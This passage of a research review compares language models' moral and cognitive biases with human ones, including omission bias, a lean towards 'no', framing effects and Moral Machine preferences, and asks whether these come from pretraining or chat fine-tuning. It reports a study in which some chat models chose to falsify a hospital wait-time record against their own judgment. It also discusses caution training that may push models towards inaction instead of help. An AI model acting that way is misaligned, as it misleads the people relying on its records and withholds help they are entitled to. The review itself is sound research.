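A respondent who always gives the majority answer would erase some effects. If 90% of people approve of an act under one wording and 60% under another, this respondent approves both times, and the 30-point effect becomes zero. Always giving the majority answer can enlarge an effect only when the human percentages lie on opposite sides of 50%.

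*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* compared ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with Iranian participants from earlier experiments, who had answered in Persian, English or Arabic, and some of its results fit this pattern. In Footbridge, 35% to 50% of each language group would push the stranger, and both models said "no". Both models also said "no" to keeping money from a lost wallet, lying on a résumé and having lunch with a judge to win a case, as did a majority of every group. 55.5% of participants agreed to take their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, and so did both models.

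The models did not always follow the most common human answer. In a three-option version of the trolley problem, both models chose to divert the trolley, while 39% of participants chose to do nothing, 34% to divert it and 27% to push the stranger.

The paper lists the models' choices as "100%", but each figure comes from a single answer. A model that answers "yes" to pushing the stranger in 37% of runs would answer "no" in 63% of these tests. The results therefore can't show whether the models were more uniform than people.

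### Survival and mortality wording in medicine

A doctor can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested whether such wording changes a model's medical advice. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when the case gave survival figures and 12% of the time when it gave mortality figures. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the model answered as 500 simulated clinicians, and that this 63-point gap was larger than the 34-point gap in earlier research on physicians.

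To tell how much more strongly GPT-4 reacted than the physicians, we need the physicians' two percentages as well as the difference between them. As in Huang's logistic model, the same push moves a percentage much less near 0% or 100% than near the middle. One way to allow for this is to compare log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' chances. GPT-4's two percentages are 3.1 apart on that scale. A 34-point gap would be 1.4 if it ran from 33% to 67%, but 4.0, larger than GPT-4's, if it ran from 65% to 99%.

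Other irrelevant features also strongly affected GPT-4's answers. It included a blood clot in the lungs among the possible diagnoses 100% of the time when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, and 26% when it opened with a history of chronic lung disease. It rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases if the patient later died and in none if the patient recovered.

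In a follow-up study, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) told a GPT model to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its replies became 50% longer and mentioned biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

### Moral Machine preferences in 52 models

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas to 52 models. They measured how much each trait changes the probability that a group is spared. A value of 0 means no preference, and 1 means always sparing the group with the first trait. People's preference for humans over pets is about 0.6, which corresponds to sparing the humans roughly 80% of the time. The paper rounds some human values differently in different places, so the table gives a range for these.

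| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 | Above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

(The GPT-4o column describes most of that family, but its smallest members sometimes differed.)

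These values are raw differences in probability, so a narrow spread can't inflate them as it can d. GPT-4 exaggerated five of the six preferences and slightly reversed the sixth. The GPT-4o models matched people on the number of lives and on gender but had a weaker preference for the young (0.2, compared with 0.5 in people). A respondent who followed human majorities would not show a weaker or reversed preference.

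Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku differed more from human participants. They preferred saving unfit people over fit people by about 0.5 and low-status people over high-status people by 0.3, whereas human participants leaned the other way on both. These models also preferred saving passengers over pedestrians.

Newer versions did not consistently match human preferences more closely. The total distance from human preferences was 0.6 to 0.8 for the GPT-4 versions and 0.9 to 1.0 for most of the GPT-4o family. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), and the next favoured pedestrians just as strongly (+0.7). Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to human preferences (the correlation between size and distance was −0.54). But bin Ahmad and Takemoto kept the prompts and general method of the earlier study that Oh and Demberg criticised,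 so uneven labels may have distorted some of these preferences, especially in small models.

### Effects that shrink, vanish or reverse

Models often exaggerate human effects in these comparisons, but not consistently enough for a researcher to calculate a model's answer from the human one. In the story about the chairman, Claude 2.1 exaggerated the human effect on judgments of intention, giving the most extreme possible answers, but its ratings of blame and praise differed less between the two versions than people's did.

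The models didn't make some of the errors that people make. Clinicians often fail to take the prevalence of a disease into account, but GPT-4 did so almost equally well in two versions of a screening problem (94% and 93%). Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers didn't change with the survival and mortality wording. It was also less likely to order a test when the case put the clinician under pressure to do so, whereas people typically give in.

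The hindsight results depended on whether respondents saw one outcome or both. Showing people both outcomes side by side reduced most of the differences in their judgments. GPT-4's differences in estimated probability, recklessness and negligence were no longer significant. Gemini Pro's only significant differences, in estimated probability, also disappeared. Claude 2.1 still showed large effects on most measures, and most of Llama 2's effects grew.

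GPT-4's average ratings in the side-by-side version still correlated with people's at 0.96. A correlation can be nearly perfect even when the effect of interest is missing, and multiplying every difference between a model's ratings by four would not change it.

Other effects changed direction:

- In a study of consent, people considered a capable adult's consent at least as valid when the person hadn't thought the decision through. The models considered it less valid.
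- In a story about causation, a motion detector goes off if anyone enters a room, and two people enter. People see one of them as less of a cause if that person was forbidden to be there. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro saw the rule-breaker as more of a cause.
- People think a student who hasn't prepared for class is slightly more likely to be called on (d = 0.18). Park and colleagues' GPT-3.5 model thought so of the prepared student, with a far larger effect (d = −2.49).

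Chu and colleagues also found reversals in accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree. In earlier research, Americans had rated a driverless car's action as more intentional than a human driver's and the car as more responsible. GPT-4 rated the car's action as less intentional overall, and GPT-3.5 rated the car as less responsible in all four accidents. The models' explanations mentioned that a car has no intentions and that its developers share the responsibility. That position is reasonable, so a model that departs from human judgment isn't necessarily making a new error.

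### Replications on newer models

Most of the moral and medical results above come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on other kinds of judgment, and they give different impressions of whether the exaggeration has faded.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some also saw an AI-generated label describing each headline's accuracy. The researchers gave three models the same headlines and a short description of each participant.

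| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points for headlines favouring one's own side over the other side | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 0 |
| Share of variation due to the accuracy label | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2 showed effects close to the human size on both measures. Llama 3.2 3B showed no political effect but a much larger label effect than people did. Part of Llama's 16.8% may come from a narrow spread of answers, because the share of variation also depends on how much the other answers vary, and Hoq and Weninger set the temperature to zero.

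*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) reports much larger errors from a test of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a range of social science experiments. These three and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, predicted the direction of an effect correctly 79% to 83% of the time. The average error in Cohen's d was 0.80 for Qwen and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the three stronger models. Chiron, a version of Qwen adapted to predict human behaviour, got the direction right 90% of the time and had an average error of 0.22.

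The stronger models were therefore no better at predicting effect sizes, but an error of 3.90 doesn't mean that they typically moved that much further than people. Each of the three gave uniform answers in both conditions of one comparison, and very small spreads elsewhere would produce enormous values of d. The percentages for direction are consistent with a set of 42 effects, where a single d that was wrong by 100 would add 2.4 to the average error. Their distributions of answers were also further from the human ones than Qwen's were, though that measure also counts a distribution that is too narrow as an error.

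To distinguish a larger reaction to wording from a narrower spread of answers, researchers need to report, for both people and models, the average under each wording, the standard deviation and the share of respondents who gave each answer. The shares matter because few respondents may have answered near the average. In one of the Iranian dilemmas, about using a comatose patient's organs to save five others, 24% of participants gave the lowest of seven moral ratings and 18% gave the highest. A model that always answered "4" could come close to their average without reproducing their disagreement.

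## Whether the biases come from pretraining or from chat fine-tuning

A moral bias could enter a model during pretraining or during chat fine-tuning. To remove it, a developer would have to change the pretraining text in the first case and the fine-tuning rewards in the second.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Models may copy omission bias from human writing, in which case a pretrained model should already have it. People tend to agree with survey questions and didn't lean towards "no" on these dilemmas, so copying them doesn't predict a lean towards "no". Writers might still answer moral questions with "no" more often than "yes", but then the pretrained model should show that lean too.

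The biases might also come from training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A model might generalise from refusing to help with risky acts to advising against acting at all, or to saying "no". If so, both biases should be weak before chat fine-tuning and grow with the amount of refusal training.

Raters could also pass their own intuitions on to the model, even if the company has no policy of caution. They judge advice rather than make the decision themselves, and people show a stronger omission bias when they judge than when they decide. As 404 Media reports, Cheung and colleagues warn that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

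A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. In the standard theory, training on ratings multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's advantage in reward and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If raters prefer the advice to do nothing in 60% of comparisons, r is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would then give that advice 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% if β is 0.1.

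Finally, the answer format may produce the effect. If a model favors the word "no", that bias should disappear when the answer options are letters instead of "yes" and "no", whichever stage of training caused it. The format can't explain a preference for inaction that remains when "yes" means inaction as often as "no" does.

### Three versions of Llama 3.1

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared a pretrained Llama 3.1, Meta's chat version of it, and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues write in their abstract that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot applications, but in their significance statement they refer more cautiously to "some evidence" for this.

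Maier told Dolan that the biases came from trying to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour, and that rating a model's responses isn't enough to detect them. A rater who sees one answer at a time can't tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the user had worded the question differently.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur, the model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by transcribing 160 psychology experiments into ordinary text and training Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's choices from the transcript up to that point. The transcripts include about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training penalized errors in predicting what participants chose, but not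 errors in predicting the instructions, and it did not reward helpful or harmless answers.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. Its average score corresponds to giving a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama. Centaur also predicted people's choices in the Moral Machine better than Llama did, although its training data did not include that experiment.

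Centaur is a useful comparison because it was also trained further after pretraining. If any further training were enough to cause the biases, Centaur should have them. The comparison is imperfect because Centaur's training changed the model in a limited way, while Meta's was probably far more extensive.

Centaur was trained directly on people's choices but did not develop a strong omission bias, which also counts against one version of the copying explanation. It may still have a bias as large as people's, as an accurate imitation should. But the experiments in its training data were mostly about learning and decision-making, so they may have included few harmful omissions to learn from.

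Other research suggests that chat fine-tuning moves models away from what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pretrained models with their fine-tuned counterparts on more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. The pretrained models predicted people's decisions better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The fine-tuned models did better on one-shot textbook games and lotteries, where people come closer to what theory recommends. Training on ratings may therefore teach a model which behaviour people endorse. If raters endorse inaction more often than they would choose it, the model's omission bias would exceed theirs.

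### Whether the pretrained model was consistent or only noisy

Study 4 covers one model family. A weak bias in a pretrained model is also hard to interpret, because the model may be answering consistently or it may be answering almost at random, which would also produce no average bias.

In Huang's logistic model, noise can hide a bias. For a model that favours neither course, with a wording shift m of 0.2, raising s (how loosely its answers follow its stance) from 0.2 to 1 cuts the gap between wordings from 46 percentage points to 10, and raising it to 2 cuts the gap to 5. Chat fine-tuning could therefore turn a barely visible bias into a large one by making answers more decisive, without making the model more susceptible to wording.

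The share of consistent pairs would help separate these possibilities. A pretrained model that favoured the same course in 95% of pairs would be largely free of the biases, but we could conclude very little from a rate of about 50%, which coin flips would also produce. With Centaur, pure noise is a less likely explanation, because it was trained to answer experimental questions. But Binz and colleagues found that in at least one task Centaur reproduced the whole spread of human behaviour, and a model whose answers vary as much as people's will usually show smaller gaps than one that nearly always gives the same answer.

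### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that pretraining is the main source of models' cognitive biases. Their experiment had five steps:

1. They chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose published fine-tuned versions differed in some of their biases.
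2. They fine-tuned each model three times on its usual dataset (Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5), changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters being trained.
3. They swapped the datasets and did the same again, which they call cross-tuning. This gave 12 models in all.
4. They scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. In the test of anchoring, for instance, the second prompt first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74% of a resource. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores mean a bias in the expected human direction.
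5. They treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions and tested whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by dataset.

The points grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by fine-tuning dataset. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same pretraining and 1.33 between models with different pretraining. It was 1.24 between models fine-tuned on the same dataset and 1.28 between models fine-tuned on different ones. The same pattern appeared in six publicly released versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

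However, the groups overlapped heavily. Grouping models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.10 and grouping them by dataset gave 0.03, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and about 0 means overlapping ones. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the dataset, but neither closely determined a model's biases.

The 32 biases include neither omission bias nor a yes–no bias. The closest are the framing effect and status quo bias, and their scores follow quite different patterns. The table gives the average over three seeds, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

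| Pretrained model and dataset | Framing effect | Status quo bias |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | −0.23 (−0.53 to 0.27) |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.04) |
| T5, Flan | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.52) |

The framing effect clearly depends on the pretrained model, since changing the dataset makes almost no difference. Status quo bias depends on neither the pretrained model nor the dataset. With OLMo and Tulu-2, changing the seed alone moved it from strongly negative to clearly positive. The general finding about 32 biases is therefore weak evidence about where omission bias comes from. Variation between seeds also matters for Study 4, because a single chat version can't show how much a bias would vary if Meta repeated the training.

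The two studies don't necessarily conflict even if omission bias behaves like the framing effect. Itzhak and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, so their result concerns the biases a model has after fine-tuning, which the pretrained model need not show. For example, the two pretrained models scored 0.00 and 0.03 on invalid arguments for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, while their published fine-tuned versions scored 0.53 and 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Llama 3.1 could have a latent omission bias that Study 4 couldn't detect.

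They also fine-tuned their models on instructions paired with example answers, but skipped the later training on ratings or preferences. Models may pick up cautious habits and raters' intuitions mainly in that later training, so an experiment without it can't rule out either explanation.

### Copying people's choices from a prompt

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily two finished chat models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B-Instruct, copy reported human behaviour. All their experiments concerned economic choices.

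The prompts first described two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one. In one condition, they also described people as preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. People's preference swayed the choice in 37.5% of runs when the fixed sum was also 10, and in 17% even when it was only 5.

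In the next experiment, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show a preference for Tenits, because anyone would take the larger sum if the two currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always included the inference that people preferred Tenits.

In the other experiments, Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion as the weight of a loss relative to that of an equal gain. Qwen's ratio was 1.74 after a report that participants in an experiment were loss averse and about 0.94 after a report that participants sought gains. GPT-4o's ratio fell less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The reported number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference.

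Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models abstracts of real meta-analyses. Without an abstract, GPT-4o's figure was 1.09. It rose to 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion and fell to 1.04 after one that reported hardly any. Qwen's figure changed much less, ranging between 1.17 and 1.05. The full papers had a similar effect on GPT-4o, although they describe loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on human biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy in models.

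This is good evidence that models can copy human behaviour without a logical reason to do so, but much weaker evidence about pretraining, because the copied material was in the prompt. In the experiment with abstracts, the prompt also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the abstract was partly following instructions. Both models had been through chat fine-tuning, which teaches models to follow such instructions.

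The findings weaken one objection to the copying explanation, which is that a model would learn to avoid omission bias from the articles that call it a mistake. If pretraining works in a similar way, those articles might strengthen the bias. But the pretrained Llama 3.1 was presumably trained on many such articles, and it showed no strong omission bias in Study 4.

### The stage and the recipe

Chat fine-tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Some models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of its OLMo models after each stage.

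*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options across training stages. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at direct preference optimization (DPO). In OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model trained through the same sequence of stages, it stayed near the pretrained level throughout. The Instruct model's preference pairs ranked an assistant's replies to users, while the Think model's ranked the quality of reasoning. The paper attributes the bias to training on preferences about how an assistant should behave, not to DPO itself.

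This result is the closest thing to direct support for the caution-training explanation. But the harmless option in a test may not be the one that requires no action, so the result doesn't establish that the same training produces omission bias.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared Llama 2 models and found that those trained on human feedback reacted less than pretrained ones to changes that bias people's survey answers. The feedback-trained models reacted more, by 81% on average, to changes that aren't meant to trigger any human bias. Training on feedback can therefore make a model more sensitive to wording and less like people, and it would have to do both to cause the "no" bias.

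Later training doesn't alter every bias. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that neither DPO nor reinforcement learning systematically changed OLMo 3 models' attitudes to risk. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that both pretraining and later training contributed to bias in OLMo-3-7B. What the paper calls deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level, while shallow bias grew at every later stage.

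A company's training method may matter as much as the training stage. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether models act on their own moral judgments. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can protect jobs by recording an average emergency-room wait of 29 minutes instead of the true 38. Reblitz-Richardson asked models which option was right for the administrator and, in a separate conversation, had them choose as if they were the administrator. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged the honest entry right but chose the false one in 20 of 32 runs.

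Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B also acted against its own judgment under pressure. Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute trained from the same pretrained Llama, showed no detectable gap between its judgment and its actions. Pretraining can't explain this difference, since both models started from the same pretrained model. Omission bias could likewise depend on Meta's fine-tuning recipe, in which case Study 4 would not apply to chat fine-tuning in general.

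Reblitz-Richardson also found a pitfall in comparing pretrained and chat models. Chat models, unlike pretrained ones, expect a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the template to test both kinds of model in the same format, the gap between judgment and action in scenarios without pressure reversed in both of the Allen Institute's chat models, but not in Meta's. This is mildly reassuring for Study 4, which used a Meta model, though removing the template could affect answers to other questions differently.

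### How well the explanations fit each bias

The idea that models simply copy omission bias from their pretraining data doesn't fit Study 4 well, because the pretrained model should then have shown the bias, and it didn't. Copying could still have given the model a latent tendency that chat fine-tuning made visible.

Caution training and raters' intuitions are both consistent with Study 4, since both shape models during chat fine-tuning. The results on questions about helping others point more towards caution training, because the models showed a large omission bias on them and people showed almost none. Raters who shared those participants' intuitions would have had little reason to reward inaction. But raters may judge advice differently from how they would decide themselves, and nobody has measured omission bias in the people who rate chatbots' answers.

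People don't show the "no" bias, so it is even harder to trace to them. It probably combines a habit learned in chat fine-tuning with an effect of the answer format. Study 4 suggests that Llama acquired the habit during that fine-tuning. In Huang's letter test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lean toward "no" largely disappeared when a letter replaced the word, which suggests that the habit, at least in that model, is one of favoring the word itself. A general tendency to decline or disapprove should have survived the change, so caution training could explain this case only if it had made the word "no" more likely.

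A model might also default to "no" when it has no clear answer. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* found the bias strongest on factual questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, and weaker when "I don't know" was an option. A model may likewise lack a clear answer to a hard dilemma. But some chat models lean towards "yes", so neither uncertainty nor chat fine-tuning produces a "no" bias in every case.

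### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would start from one pretrained model and make several chat versions that differ only in their preference data, repeating each with several seeds:

- One version would use the ordinary data.
- Another would leave out the pairs that reward refusal or caution. If omission bias fell sharply, caution training would be the likely cause.
- Another would keep those pairs but balance how often the preferred answer begins with "yes" or "no". If the lean towards "no" disappeared and omission bias stayed, the two would have separate causes.
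- Another would use raters who see the answers to both versions of a dilemma side by side and mark down contradictions. If omission bias survived the removal of cautious examples but fell here, raters' intuitions would be the better explanation.

Researchers would test the pretrained model and every chat version with the four questions that vary the default and the answer word independently, once in words and once with letters. They would also need to estimate m and s separately. If the pretrained model were as susceptible as the chat versions and differed only in being noisier, the bias would have come from pretraining.

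Another test would take much less compute because it needs no new training. Llama 3.1 8B is available in its pretrained form, in Meta's chat version and as Tulu 3, which has published checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of training. Running the four questions on all of them would show whether the biases appear under both Meta's and Tulu 3's fine-tuning recipes and, for Tulu 3, at which stage.

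## How to tell an exaggerated human bias from a distortion found only in models

If chat fine-tuning gives a model its preference for inaction, as the comparison of Llama versions suggests, that preference could resemble human omission bias without having the same cause. Cheung and colleagues write that models amplify human biases, and a reader could easily take this to mean that research on people also explains the models. The reasoning would go like this:

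1. People favour an option more when it requires no act, and psychologists know why.
2. A model given the same dilemmas leans in the same direction.
3. A similar cause must therefore be at work in the model.
4. Whatever strengthens or weakens the bias in people will therefore do the same in the model.

This reasoning could apply to omission bias, though every step of it is open to doubt. It doesn't apply to the "no" bias, because people showed little or none of it.

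### From a shared effect to a shared cause

Psychologists disagree about why people prefer inaction. Baron and Ritov have pointed to loss aversion and to a distinction between direct and indirect causation, while Connolly and Reb think vaccination choices depend on the regret people expect to feel. A chatbot won't live with the results of its advice, so expected regret can't affect it the way it affects a parent deciding about a vaccine. But the chatbot might still have learned the same pattern from people who wrote about their regrets.

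A fair comparison also requires a sound test. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) reported uncompromising decisions that seem to exaggerate human priorities, but Oh and Demberg showed that the test had distorted the results.

Even in a sound test, a model leaning in the same direction as people is weak evidence that the two biases have the same cause. Suppose the model would always lean that way if its bias had the same cause, and would do so half the time if the cause were unrelated. By Bayes' theorem, a match then doubles the odds of a shared cause, for example raising its probability from 50% to 67%. If the unrelated cause were training for caution, and this produced a lean towards inaction 80% of the time, a match would raise the probability only from 50% to 56%.

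Moderators, the factors that make an effect larger or smaller, can provide much better evidence. If the model also matched people on four moderators, with an even chance of matching each by luck, the odds of a shared cause would be 32 to 1. But a moderator produces an interaction between two experimental changes, and the models that Cui, Li and Zhou tested reproduced interactions less often than main effects.

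### Thirty acts with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues criticise the opposite inference, from models to people, which researchers would need to replace human participants with models. Their experiment is relevant to both, because if people and models react differently to the same change, neither is a good guide to the other.

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words, or even a single letter, to change their meaning greatly. For instance, someone who had cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The 374 American participants rated either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, and the researchers repeated each query ten times.

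| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, original acts | – | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, reworded acts | – | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average shift after rewording, in points | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

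The near-perfect match on the original acts was easy to achieve, because people's average ratings of these acts were all either at least 2.4 or at most −1.96. A rater who gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would also have achieved a correlation of 0.99.

The reworded acts are a harder test. GPT-4o mini rated all 30 on the same side of the midpoint as the originals, while people's average rating changed sides for eight. Some of the new versions are absurd, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A model might treat these as mistakes, despite the instruction that strange wording was not an error. But others are ordinary. When taking a shortcut to win a marathon was changed to running on the course to win it, people's average rating rose from −2.51 to +1.22, while GPT-4o mini's went from −3.80 to −3.90.

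Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise according to how similar texts are in wording rather than meaning. This might also help explain contradictory yes/no answers. "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" differ by one word, so a model that relied too much on wording would tend to answer both the same way. That wouldn't explain why some models lean towards "no" and others towards "yes". Models also reverse their answers correctly when they have a firm stance, so they don't simply ignore the changed word.

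The experiment has several limits. The ratings from Llama and Centaur moved more than half as far as people's, and after a correction for multiple tests, their correlations between original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from the human one. The models' prompts also included sample scenarios with ratings, and no such samples appear in the description of the human survey. None of the four models reasons before answering. Reasoning greatly reduced contradictions in several Claude models, so it might also make a model more likely to detect a changed word.

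Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as able to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. A single failure refutes that claim, but it doesn't show that Centaur predicts badly in the kinds of task it was trained on. Centaur's ratings of the reworded acts correlated at 0.92 with those of the original Llama, so training on millions of human choices made little difference in this experiment.

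### Prediction without a shared cause

A defender of the comparison between models and people could give up the claim that their biases have the same causes and argue only that research on people can predict a model's answers. Those predictions might hold even if the model arrives at its answers in a completely different way, just as a tide table predicts the tides without containing anything like the moon's gravity.

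Models that match people's ratings of the original acts may not match their ratings of reworded ones. After the rewording, the models' ratings still correlated with people's at 0.46 to 0.64, but people's ratings of the original acts correlated with their ratings of the reworded ones at 0.54. A researcher could therefore have predicted people's new ratings about as well as the models did by reusing the old human averages. Llama's 0.64 is somewhat higher, but with only 30 acts its 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.81, which includes 0.54.

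The predictions may also be least reliable for difficult dilemmas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments where people largely agreed, but failed to capture the range of views where people disagreed. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did, and a prompt that encouraged the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. Omission bias and wording effects are easiest to see in close cases, which are probably often the ones that divide people.

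Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds like people to every possible input. Any practical model must therefore respond differently from people to some inputs. But the proof doesn't identify which ones, so a model could still predict people's responses well in a limited field.

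They also cite Harding and colleagues' argument that researchers would have to check a simulation against real participants, and could then just use the participants' data. This is a strong objection to replacing people with models, but a much weaker one to using human research to study models. Recruiting participants is slow and expensive, whereas sending a model another prompt takes seconds. Human findings can therefore be useful even if they predict a model's answers badly, because researchers can use them to choose which changes to the prompt to test.

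### Six tests for a human-like bias

Researchers can use the following tests before describing a bias as an exaggerated human one or as unique to models:

1. Give people and models the same items and answer format. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* kept the original wording, options and rating scale for its main comparison. It then checked separately for position and label effects, because a format that works well for people can distort a model's answers.
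2. Check that the same change moves both groups in the same direction.
3. Compare the sizes on a raw scale, such as percentage points, because a narrow spread of answers inflates Cohen's d.
4. Change the answer format. A preference for inaction should remain when letters or free text replace "yes" and "no", while a preference for the word "no" should not.
5. Vary the known moderators. For example, people showed much less omission bias about a vaccine that would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, so an exaggerated version of that bias in a model should shrink too.
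6. Give people the test that revealed the effect before calling it unique to models.

The human control must also be large enough for a finding of no effect to be meaningful. Suppose 474 people answer one dilemma that divides them evenly, with half seeing each wording. The margin of error on the gap between the wordings is about 9 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real lean of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 people per wording, or answers to several dilemmas.

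### Applying the tests

The table applies these tests to six effects. The fourth column shows whether people took the same test as the models.

| Effect | Direction | Relative size | Same test? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | Same as in people on moral dilemmas | Larger in models; on questions about helping, about 49 points against almost none | Yes in Cheung and colleagues' studies, no in OMIT | Probably an exaggerated human bias on moral dilemmas, but the questions about helping don't fit |
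| "No" bias | Towards "no" in most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested; no clear lean in people | Gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points against 4.6 | Yes, with reversed questions | Very probably a distortion in those models, but not in all models |
| Position effects | Varies between models; people tend to favour the first option in written lists | Unknown | No | Undecided, since people also have position effects |
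| Verdict attachment | Towards affirming in some models, like acquiescence in people | Up to +0.42 in models; no human figure on this scale | No | Undecided |
| Option labels | Varies between models | New labels changed 20% to 53% of choices; no human figure | No | Probably a distortion in models, but nobody has checked people |
| Survival or mortality wording | Same as in people for GPT-4; no effect in Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63 points in GPT-4 against 34 in physicians | No, the human figure comes from earlier research | Possibly exaggerated in GPT-4, but not in models generally |

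Omission bias has come closest to passing all the tests for an exaggerated human bias. But the questions about helping are evidence against simple exaggeration, because people showed almost no bias on them, while the models showed a bias of 49 points. The models may have an exaggerated human bias on some questions and a separate tendency, perhaps from being trained to be cautious, on others.

Whether a position effect looks like an exaggerated human bias or a distortion found only in models could depend on the answer format. Huang found that in ordinary yes/no questions, every sizable position effect in the Claude models favoured the last option, while both Gemini models favoured the first. With other pairs of labels, the same model could favour the opposite position. A human comparison would therefore need to use exactly the same labels in the same order.

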